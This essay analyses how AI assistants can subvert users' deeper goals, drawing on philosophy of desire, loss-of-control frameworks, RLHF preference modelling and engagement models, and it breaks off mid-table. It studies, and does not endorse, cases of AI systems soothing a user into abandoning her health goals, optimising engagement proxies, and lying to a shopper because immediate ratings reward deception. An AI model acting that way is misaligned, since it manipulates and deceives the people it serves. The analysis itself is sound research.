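# How capable AI systems can subvert people's higher-order goals

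## What higher-order goals are and where AI systems meet them

A higher-order goal is one that goes beyond a person's immediate wants. It may be a long-term project such as learning a profession, an end that many smaller goals serve, or a wish to be a certain kind of person. AI systems now take part in many of the small steps people take toward such goals. People ask them for code, drafts, explanations and advice, and recommendation systems choose much of what people read and watch. A system can do each step well and still leave the person further from the higher-order goal. It subverts that goal when it does this through the person's own choices or judgement, by a process the person would not approve of after informed, unhurried thought.

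Philosophers have analysed what it means to want different wants, and economists have studied why people act against their own plans. More recently, AI researchers have asked what their training methods encourage AI systems to do to users.

### Three kinds of higher-order goal

An invented example helps distinguish the term's different meanings. Mara is a trainee programmer. Tonight she wants an exercise finished. She also wants to become a competent programmer and to be someone who works things out.

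Mara does the exercise to pass the course, and she takes the course to become competent, so competence is an end that her lower-level goals serve. This relation has little to do with how long the actions take. Turning a key to open a door takes only a second, but it also involves a means and an end.

Competence is also a long-term aim that competes with what Mara wants now, which at eleven at night is to go to bed. Economists call the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate "present bias". Suppose that working through the exercise takes Mara 10 units of effort and brings her 15 units of benefit some months later, and that she counts anything not immediate at half its value. Yesterday, when effort and benefit both lay in the future, she weighed 5 units of effort against 7.5 of benefit and planned to do the work herself. Tonight the effort is immediate, so she weighs 10 against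 7.5 and asks an AI assistant for the answer, though her aims have not changed.

Her wish to be someone who works things out is of a third kind, a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. She wants her desire to work on the problem to motivate her more than her desire for a ready answer. Second-order desires need not be long-term; for example, a man in the middle of a quarrel can want to stop wanting to win it for the next five minutes.

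*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences change when people deal with AI, treats preferences as layered. In its account, people have passing urges, practical goals, standing commitments and general values all at once, and these sometimes conflict. The paper contrasts this view with an assumption it attributes to much AI research, that people have a stable set of preferences which their choices only reveal.

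### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of second-order desires in a 1971 paper on free will, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Smokers who wish they had no craving can smoke if they want to, yet their freedom seems impaired. This is a problem for the familiar view, which lecture notes from Pomona College summarise, that people act freely if nothing prevents them from doing what they want.

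Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as eat cheesecake or go to the gym. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with Frankfurt's example of a psychotherapist who wants to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand a patient. The therapist has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because she doesn't want to take the drug. A frustrated dieter who wants her desire for health to override her desire for sugar has both. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example close to Mara's: "I want to want to concentrate on my work."

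Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts, who all want to take the drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition to act on his desire to abstain, but he can't resist the craving and takes the drug against his own will. The willing addict has a second-order volition to act on his craving. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions makes someone a person, and he counted small children and all non-human animals as wantons.

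On this theory, people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. The willing addict therefore acts of his own free will, unlike the unwilling addict. Frankfurt distinguished this from having a free will, which requires that a person could have had a different will if they had wanted it. The willing addict lacks a free will, as the Pomona notes explain, because the craving would have moved him whatever he thought of it. His will matches his wishes, but he did not bring the match about. Frankfurt wrote that people in this position can still feel that they lack freedom of the will when they realise that the match is "only a happy chance". Critics have pressed the theory on how much it matters where a second-order volition came from.

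Suppose Mara takes the finished solution tonight while wishing she had acted on her interest in the problem instead. She then resembles the unwilling addict, though her case is milder because she could have resisted, but she was tired and the answer was very near. If she stopped caring which desire she acted on, she would be closer to the wanton, and if she came to like being a person who gets answers quickly, she would be closer to the willing addict. A log of her requests would look the same in all three cases, so a developer who studies only what people ask for cannot tell which kind of user it has.

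### Goal hierarchies and control

Frankfurt's theory concerns which motive a person acts on. It is much less useful for judging whether the things a person achieves serve a larger goal, and a framework from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) suits that question better. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that most of the debate over losing control to AI is about people failing to constrain an AI system, and that hardly anyone defines control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and to "reliably achieve those goals", where the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a person who plans to win the lottery without cheating doesn't control the outcome either. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and systems far short of superintelligence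 can cause that loss.

In this framework, goals form a hierarchy. Operational goals, at the bottom, are concrete, procedural and easy to check. Tactical goals come next, followed by strategic goals, which are long-term and often hard to specify. At the top are ideals, which may provide a mission, a distant vision, or the ultimate reason someone pursues the other goals. For Mara, finishing the exercise is an operational goal, passing the course is a tactical one, and becoming competent is a strategic one. Being someone who works things out is best read as an ideal. A goal's level depends on whose point of view one takes. Hiring one driver is operational for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver.

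Chin and colleagues name four conditions for control:

- People must be able to set goals and to re-set them when circumstances change.
- They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is going on, decide, intervene, and sense again.
- They need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- Their lower-level goals must align with the higher ones, so that work towards the former contributes to the latter. Two goals are misaligned when work towards one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant to each other when it makes no difference.

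Control therefore comes in levels, and people can keep it at one level while losing it at another. A truck driver who skids on a wet road loses control for a moment but may still deliver the parcels on time. The reverse case matters more here. Chin and colleagues describe people whom recommended content draws towards extremism. These people may still believe in a fair and peaceful society while adopting new lower-level goals that no longer support it. Even if they achieve all of these new goals, they have lost control at the higher level.

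Chin and colleagues put the same idea in notation, writing control as a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s, where a system is whatever a person uses to reach the goal. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is likely to attain it. A person can have a "yes" for one goal and a "no" for another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. Mara together with an assistant that writes her code is an excellent system for finishing exercises but may be a poor one for becoming competent, and she could not tell that from the first "yes".

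The framework is conceptual. Its incidents and hypothetical cases show that such losses are possible, not how common they are. The framework is also neutral about the goals themselves. If Mara's ideals and everything below them changed so that the whole hierarchy was consistent again, she would count as fully in control, whatever had caused the change.

### How Mara's goals come apart

Mara often achieves her three goals together. On a good evening, she struggles with the exercise, finishes it, learns something and is pleased with how she did it. The assistant makes it easier for her to achieve one goal without the others.

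If the assistant writes the whole program, the exercise is done in a minute, but her competence may hardly improve and her wish to be someone who works things out goes unmet. If it gives her an excellent lesson, explaining each line and setting her short drills, she finishes the exercise and becomes more competent. But she has followed a plan someone else made, and she may notice that she still asks for help as soon as she is stuck. If she closes the assistant and spends four hours on a fault that turns out to be a mistyped setting, she has spent the evening being the person she wants to be, but the exercise is unfinished and she has learned little about programming.

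Much of the help an assistant gives does no harm to a person's goals at any level. If Mara already knows how to format a file and asks the assistant to do it, she gives up nothing she cares about. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the task is irrelevant to her higher goals. A professional with a deadline and no wish to learn an obscure library may type the same request as Mara and be right to want the finished code. The assistant can't tell from the wording alone which case it is facing, and how it responds depends on how its developer trained it.

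### How developers train an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This makes the model fluent but doesn't make it helpful. Further training changes how it responds to requests. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which each reply receives a numerical score called the reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the conversation so far. Training adjusts the policy so that replies with a high reward become more likely.

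In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is derived from people's choices. Raters look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the preference model, to predict them. The assistant then produces new replies, and the preference model scores them because people could never rate that many themselves. Training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that score well.

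To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise. It holds that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches certainty. For two replies A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), and β set to 1, the formula becomes:

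P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training the preference model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people build their preferences from reasons and values, which a single number leaves out. A rater comparing two replies to Mara judges the code in front of them, not what Mara will be able to do in six months.

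Human ratings are now only part of the process. Developers also use tasks that a program can grade, for instance by running code against a set of tests or comparing an answer with a known solution. The reward then depends on whether the reply solves the problem, not on what the user learned. Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant, Claude, and Anthropic says it has "a crucial role in our training process". The company treats the document as the final authority, with which all other training and instructions should agree. The document separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, which is roughly the distinction between Mara's exercise and her competence. Including the distinction does not ensure that the trained model will act on it, and Anthropic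 calls training models "a difficult task".

An AI system trained in these ways can undermine a higher-order goal by four routes, which Chin and colleagues' conditions for control help to locate. It can serve a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a finished exercise or a high rating, which then drifts away from the higher-order goal. It can change what Mara wants, so that she no longer cares whether she works things out, which damages the setting of goals. It can lower her vigilance, the attention she gives to whether its output is correct and serves her aims, and so weaken the sensing that her control loop depends on. Or it can take over judgement and skill, until she cannot do the work, or assess it, on her own.

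## When a goal counts as subverted

A higher-order goal is subverted when three conditions hold: the person moves further from the goal or gives it up, their own choices or judgement cause this, and they would not endorse the process on informed reflection. Nobody has to intend the result, and a developer who only wants satisfied users can cause it without noticing.

The last condition causes most of the difficulty because people who have changed often judge the change differently than they would have beforehand. It therefore matters whose judgment counts and when they make it.

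### Neighbouring cases

If Mara falls ill before her exam, her goal is set back but not subverted, because nothing has interfered with her judgement. An assistant's honest mistake is harder to classify. Suppose it misdescribes a piece of software and she loses a week. She regrets the result, but she may well endorse having relied on a source that is usually right and admits its errors. She would judge that reliance differently if the assistant had hidden its uncertainty because confident answers get better ratings.

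Honest persuasion also works through judgement. Someone might give Mara good reasons to leave programming for medicine, and she might check them and agree. She would drop a goal she had held for years, but nobody would have subverted it. Honest persuasion can still work when the person knows exactly what the persuader did and why. In personal growth, people come to care about new things without anyone persuading them, and they often endorse the change once they understand it.

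Deference can be harmless too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower their users, points out that children properly defer to their parents and that some adults choose to submit to another's authority. Whether deference is harmful depends on what it leads to. It can even protect a higher-order goal, as when a smoker who wants to quit asks a friend to keep the cigarettes.

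In the same paper's example of harmless deskilling, a traveller starts using GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars, but she still gets where she wants to go. Sharma and colleagues argue that deskilling disempowers people only when they need the lost skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Whether deskilling subverts a goal also depends on the person's goals, so a sailor who wants to master traditional navigation loses something that a commuter doesn't.

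### Two test cases

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

In an extended version of the story, the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she gave the first instruction.

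Alice might also ask for fast food simply because she is hungry, or because her doctor has told her that she no longer needs the diet. Her goal seems to have been subverted only in the case where she was soothed, and a good criterion should distinguish that case from the other two.

*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes a contrasting case. Bill has never been a fan of classical music, but he decides to open himself up to it. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys an annual subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relieve his stress at work or make him look sophisticated, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. Suppose an AI system chooses the nightly pieces and discusses them with him, and after two years he loves the music. If a criterion counted this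 change as subversion, it would also count a good deal of education as subversion.

We might use four criteria to judge whether a change in someone's goals counts as subversion: whether the person approves of the change beforehand, whether they approve of it afterwards, how good the process behind it was, and how they would have changed without the AI system.

### Why approval should count for anything

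We need to know why a person's approval matters before we can say when it is required. On Frankfurt's account, Alice's wish not to be moved by her craving has authority over the craving because it is a higher-order desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why being higher-order gives a desire that authority. He argued that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding it to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Alice might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and appealing to a third order raises the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that people can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this arbitrary, because deciding to ask no more questions does not explain why the desire at which a person stops is more their own.

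Watson instead sorts motives by their source. Some come from a judgement that a thing is worth having, while others arise whatever the person thinks of them. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value at all in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On this view, Alice's instruction has authority because it expresses her judgement about how to live. Her second-order volition follows from that judgement and adds no authority of its own.

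This handles the case of hungry Alice well. Watson describes desires that make people think something is worthwhile only while they want it. Later, they regret having thought so. If at ten at night Alice thinks a burger is a sensible dinner, but she doesn't think so at noon or the next morning, her values are the ones she holds at noon.

The soothed Alice is a harder case because she is calm, and her considered picture of a good life now allows fast food every day. Watson observes that people can step back from some of their values only by relying on others, and never from all of them at once. The assistant has partly shaped the values that the soothed Alice would use to judge her own change.

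### Approval beforehand

One response is to defer to the earlier Alice and count a change as subversion if the person would have rejected it in advance. This test correctly counts the soothing as subversion. Taken literally, though, it also counts the case where Alice has new medical advice, since she told the assistant to refuse *any* later request. One could instead ask what the earlier Alice would have said if she had known about the doctor's advice. That is more sensible, but it replaces her actual approval with a guess about her informed judgement.

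The larger problem is that the criterion holds people to their initial preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot built around the initial preferences of Charlie, a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. Asking him about his preferences again at intervals might not help, because a person who is locked in may repeat the same preference.

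Following a person's earlier wishes also doesn't always serve the person who has to live with the results. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike living as one. If only his approval beforehand counts, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one even though he dislikes it.

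Bill could approve in advance of taking a class, but Callard argues that he could not yet appreciate the value he hoped to find. She distinguishes self-cultivators, who change to serve values they already have, from aspirants, who try to acquire a new value for its own sake. Callard was a self-cultivator when she gave up vegetarianism while visiting her family in Hungary, because she valued being a good guest and knew exactly what the change was for. Bill is an aspirant. He can say that he is pursuing the intrinsic value of music, but the words have "a hollow ring" because he does not appreciate that value yet.

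Some philosophers doubt that such a change can be rational. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whom Callard discusses, argued that when a decision will alter someone's core preferences, such as having a child or emigrating, the person before and the person after have different grounds for choosing, so any verdict arbitrarily favours one of them. L. A. Paul suggested that a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences could make such a decision rational. Callard objects that this reason is too indiscriminate, because it supports having a child and emigrating equally well. Her objection also applies to a loose version of approval beforehand. If Bill's general willingness to change were enough to license his love of music, a similar willingness in Alice would license the soothing.

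Callard defends aspiration by pointing to university students. In her view, they have a tenuous grasp of something valuable, know that it is tenuous and work to improve it. This distinguishes them from informed shoppers, who would already know what the education was worth to them, and from small children, who would leave that knowledge to their teachers. A teacher can help without taking over the work of improving that grasp. Callard's best teacher would listen intently and then say "Another sentence", and the next sentence expressed the student's thought, not the teacher's. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard writes that a person who acts on proleptic reasons is aware of a defect in their own appreciation and feels the need to improve it.

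*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book *Aspiration*, accepts that she describes a real phenomenon but calls her theory "more baffling than enlightening". The reviewer objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no actual desire for them. If the reviewer is right, Bill may have enjoyed a few pieces from the start, and ordinary desire would explain much of what followed. The two sides disagree about how to explain his change, but neither denies that people can come to value what they once found dull. A criterion for subversion that rules this out is too strict.

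### Approval afterwards

Asking Bill at the end gives the right answer, since he is glad to have changed. But the soothed Alice is glad too, so the same test gives the wrong answer for her. Carroll and colleagues say that judging everything by a person's final preferences gives "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores the person's earlier views. A system can then earn approval by improving someone's life or by changing what that person approves of.

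Approval can go wrong in this way without any manipulator. The philosopher Jon Elster called one such process adaptive preference formation in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. The fox's belief that he cannot have the grapes changes his preference without his noticing. If satisfied wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would not harm him. But his contentment cannot justify keeping them from him, because he is only content as a result of being unable to get them. Similarly, if Alice came to think that she would never manage the diet, she might decide that health was overrated.

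Fitting one's wants to one's options is sometimes wise, though. Elster contrasted the fox with people who plan their own character, shaping their wants to suit limits they know they have. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) shows how hard it is to state the difference. Both changes have causes, so causation can't distinguish them. The fox's change is unconscious, but so is the formation of many ordinary preferences, such as the wish to eat or sleep. Colburn also argues against the idea that the planner differs in being guided by higher-order preferences, using an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has grown up believing that she must obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and she also strongly wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. Bringing the first desire into line with the second would hardly make her more autonomous, because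 her upbringing has shaped the higher-order desire itself.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, extends the worry to a person's whole life. Brainwashers could condition a woman so severely that all her desires fit together and she keeps developing her life along the lines they set. Telling her the truth afterwards might not help, since some conditioning is so strong that people still approve of its results after learning about it. Disclosure therefore makes later approval a better criterion, because it exposes milder cases, but the criterion can still fail when the conditioning is severe.

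### The quality of the process

For this reason Christman made autonomy depend on history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his three conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
- The person's self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

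These conditions separate the test cases better than either form of approval does. If, halfway through the soothing, a friend had shown Alice that the assistant played down every worry she voiced because doing so raised her satisfaction, she would presumably have resisted. In the case where Alice gets new medical advice, she would have no reason to object to how she changed her mind. Bill attended to the process throughout and arranged much of it himself.

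Mele points out that the rationality condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed, so someone who formed a desire sensibly could still meet the condition while holding it irrationally now. For example, Alice might adopt her diet for good medical reasons and later cling to it in a panic that harms her. Mele reports that Christman also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

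Christman gives a good reason not to replace all this with a list of forbidden techniques. For any process that someone names as subverting autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. For example, Alice might ask the assistant to nag her, hide the takeaway menus and praise her extravagantly for eating lentils. The flattery would then serve her higher-order goal, as she intended.

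It is hard to say what inhibits self-reflection. Gerald Dworkin, whose theory of autonomy resembles Frankfurt's, wrote that we need a principled way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Colburn offers a partial answer with his idea of covert influence, which can explain someone's commitment only while it stays hidden from them. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience starts to want ice cream and thinks it is for the taste. Once they learn about the adverts, they either find a reason of their own for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the adverts alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. The fox's change is covert in the same sense, and so is the soothing if it would stop working once Alice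 understood it.

Colburn holds that people decide for themselves only if they are free from covert influence, but he leaves open whether that is sufficient. It probably isn't, because a delivery app could openly announce that it sends discounts when its customers are tired, and Alice could know this and still give in every time. The app would hide nothing, but it would still work by exploiting a weakness. A good process should therefore let people know what is influencing them, give them reasons they can weigh, and not exploit their weaknesses.

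Bill's case shows that one can apply these requirements too strictly. Much of his progress may have come from repetition, as pieces that sounded shapeless in March became familiar by June. Callard treats a change as a person's own work when it responds to what the person takes to be reasons. She admits that some cases are hard to place, such as taking up exercise under peer pressure. Bill had a reason to keep listening, but no argument could have shown him in advance that the music was beautiful. His case is acceptable because he chose the exposure, knew roughly how it worked and could have stopped.

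A good process can still lead to a bad outcome. Mara might decide against programming because of an honest argument that turns out to be mistaken. She would have reason to regret her decision, but nobody would have subverted her goal.

### Comparison with life without the system

Whether a system changed someone's preferences is a poor test of whether it subverted their goals. Carroll and colleagues reasonably say that a system influences people's preferences if those preferences develop differently from how they would have without it. Without the nightly pieces and conversations, Bill might never have come to love the music, so the system influenced him, and he is better off for it. Alice might have drifted back to fast food anyway because of long working hours. By this test, the assistant would then not have subverted her goal, even though it worked on her in a way she would have hated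 to discover.

What people would have wanted without an AI system isn't always good for them. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer who treats those wants as the standard gives up the chance to improve on them. If the designer forbids any departure from that standard, the system's only option in most of the paper's examples is to do nothing.

The comparison is also hard to make. If Alice has used assistants every day since school, nobody can say with much confidence what she would have wanted without them. An experiment that compares people who use a system with people who don't can show its average effect, but not its effect on Alice.

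### Combining the criteria

None of the four criteria can settle the matter alone, but they can answer different questions. The comparison helps to establish whether the system caused the change. Whether the change counts as subversion then depends mostly on the quality of the process, and approval is evidence of that quality. Before the change, it is better to ask Bill whether he accepts the classes and the nightly listening than whether he approves of the tastes he may end up with. Afterwards, Alice's approval is stronger evidence if she gives it when calm, with a full account of what the assistant did and why its developers had trained it to do so.

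Under this combined test, the soothed Alice's goals were subverted if the assistant caused her change and she would have rejected its method had she understood it. Bill's goals were not subverted. The hungry Alice's values have not changed, so her assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her present one.

Thorough conditioning remains a hard case. If someone still approves of the change after learning fully how it happened, calling it subversion means overriding their sincere and informed judgment. That would require strong evidence about the process, such as signs that it damaged the person's ability to consider alternatives. Disliking the resulting values would not be enough.

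### Situational disempowerment

Researchers who study real conversations can seldom ask users any of these questions. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single chat transcripts because of privacy restrictions, so they defined a form of disempowerment that can occur within one situation. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality;
- they make value judgements that are not authentic to their own values;
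- they act in ways that do not fit their values, or others do so on their behalf.

An interaction with an assistant disempowers the user to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead the person to believe that the area is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might not distort the facts but pressure the person, without their noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or the person might see the forest's importance and want to protect it, but lack the time to write a public comment and ask the assistant to draft one, which then fails to express their position.

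Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep guiding principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. They think each person has to discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgements for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if its judgements are good.

The definition captures much of what matters about subversion. It does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it allows for degrees. It also separates accurate belief from authenticity, since someone can be entirely true to their values while acting on false beliefs. When Mara takes a finished answer although she values working things out, her action conflicts with her values, so the third part of the definition applies.

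The definition is broader than subversion in one respect, because any false belief counts, including one that comes from an honest mistake. It is narrower in other respects. Sharma and colleagues say it concerns outcomes, not capacities, so Mara's slow loss of competence doesn't count in itself. But they warn that repeated instances compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs or inauthentic values may end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions.

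The definition's most important omission concerns changes in a person's values. The first part of the definition covers Alice's case if the assistant falsely told her that her diet made no difference to her health. But if it only led her to care less about her health, whether it subverted her goal depends on whether her earlier or present values are authentic, and the definition has no test for deciding this based on how she came to hold them.

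Transcripts rarely reveal a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly look for disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes the patient's understanding of their own health. This potential becomes actual disempowerment if the doctor fails to do what the patient considers to be in their best interest. In a conversation, one sign of actual disempowerment is regret, as when a user writes "I can't believe I listened to what you said". The absence of regret proves little. The soothed Alice, for example, would express none.

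## Short-term metrics in place of deeper aims

An AI system can undermine a person's higher-order goal without changing the person's values. This happens when developers optimize the system for a proxy that diverges from the goal.

For example, a company that runs a programming tutor can observe whether Mara clicks, how long she stays and whether she presses the thumbs-up button, but not whether she is becoming competent. It picks session length as its score. It then runs A/B tests, which give different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users, and keeps the version that scores higher. Early on, the winning versions are mostly better tutors, and people stay because they are learning. Later, someone tests a version that ends every answer with a teaser for another topic, and sessions get longer again. The company keeps that version too, without intending to waste Mara's evenings,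 because its data doesn't show whether people are staying because of better teaching or because of the teasers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

The company optimises the tutor for Mara's clicks and ratings, so she can correct it by leaving or giving it bad ratings only if her behaviour reflects her aims. Her behaviour may not reflect them if she stays on impulse, or if she rates an answer before she can know whether it helped her.

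### A user with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose users sometimes act on impulse. It compares them to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to refill it. The platform in the model aims to make its users as well off as possible and has no profit motive, but it can observe only what they do.

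Each user in the model consists of two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user actually wants. Four quantities determine what happens when Mara opens an app to watch short programming clips:

- v is the average value of a clip to system 2 while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the same time.
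- q is the chance, after each clip, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that a clip appeals to system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

Her visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) clips on average and gains v − W from each. Once system 2 has had enough, she keeps watching for as long as each clip catches system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) clips on average, which are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. Adding the phases gives:

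Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the expected net benefit is negative. Suppose W is 1, q is 0.8 and v is 1.6, and the platform gradually selects clips with more pull.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips per visit | Net benefit to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
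| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| above 0.75 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Engagement rises by 60% while Mara's benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. A platform that took session length as a sign of happiness would see steady improvement until Mara suddenly deleted the app.

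Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform instead finds clips that hold system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.83 with no moreishness, Mara again watches six clips, but her benefit is 3.6. Moreishness and value often change together, because a gripping clip may also be a better one. Suppose each clip's value rises by 0.8 for every unit of p. Six clips then correspond to a p of 0.5 and a benefit of 4, the best she can get from that range of content. Raising p further lowers her benefit until it reaches zero at about 11.5 clips. An average of six clips per visit could therefore mean a benefit of 2, 3.6 or 4, and the platform can't tell which from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a well-meaning outsider would face this difficulty, such as someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a user's feed based on their past activity.

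The model also shows why Mara's choices do so little to correct the platform. She often acts on impulse during a visit. Before a visit, she can only choose whether to use the app as it is, and using it is still better for her than the alternative whenever p is below 0.75. She therefore keeps returning to a version that serves her worse than the one she started with.

This result is theoretical and does not measure how much real content resembles chips. It assumes that Mara can accurately predict what a visit is worth to her. If she underestimated her own impulses, she might keep returning even when the app made her worse off. The model also assumes that her reflective preferences are the ones that count, which is more reasonable for Mara at eleven at night than for someone whose long-term plans are merely strict.

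### Ratings that come before the outcome

A calm and careful person can also give misleading feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, attribute this to timing. The value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it, but people usually rate an assistant at the end of the conversation. They have to rely on a prediction of the outcome, which the assistant has just influenced.

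To make this precise, let the conversation end at time k. The person's utility is the sum of the rewards that follow over the next N steps:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

Here s is the state of the world, a is what the person does, θ stands for their preferences, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the conversation has left the person in state of mind z. Liang and colleagues then distinguish two values:

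Foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ) over s, weighted by b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ) over s, weighted by P(s | w)

The weights b(s | z) are the person's beliefs about the world after the conversation. The weights P(s | w) come from a world model, which predicts outcomes from information w that developers can keep separate from anything the assistant said. The state of mind z appears in both formulas because a misled buyer buys the wrong thing whichever formula is used. Only the foresight value also uses the buyer's mistaken beliefs to judge how good the purchase is.

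In Liang and colleagues' shopping example, a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very high standard of sharpness, but none of the three on offer has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. They set the buyer's utility at 0 for purchasing nothing and −1 for a purchase that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a buyer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

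Suppose the chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K, and the buyer chooses it and is 90% sure that it is the cheapest suitable one. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the actual utility is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the buyer leaves with nothing and both values are 0. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone would prefer the lie 69% of the time when judging by foresight, but 27% of the time when judging by hindsight. Training on the immediate judgement therefore makes the lie more likely, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to deceive.

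Liang and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made a choice and then indicated which of two conversations it preferred. It judged straight after the conversation in one condition, and in another, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether its chosen item met the requirement. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 test cases.

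They used two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the assistant on the recorded comparisons themselves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it through a preference model, as in standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
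| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
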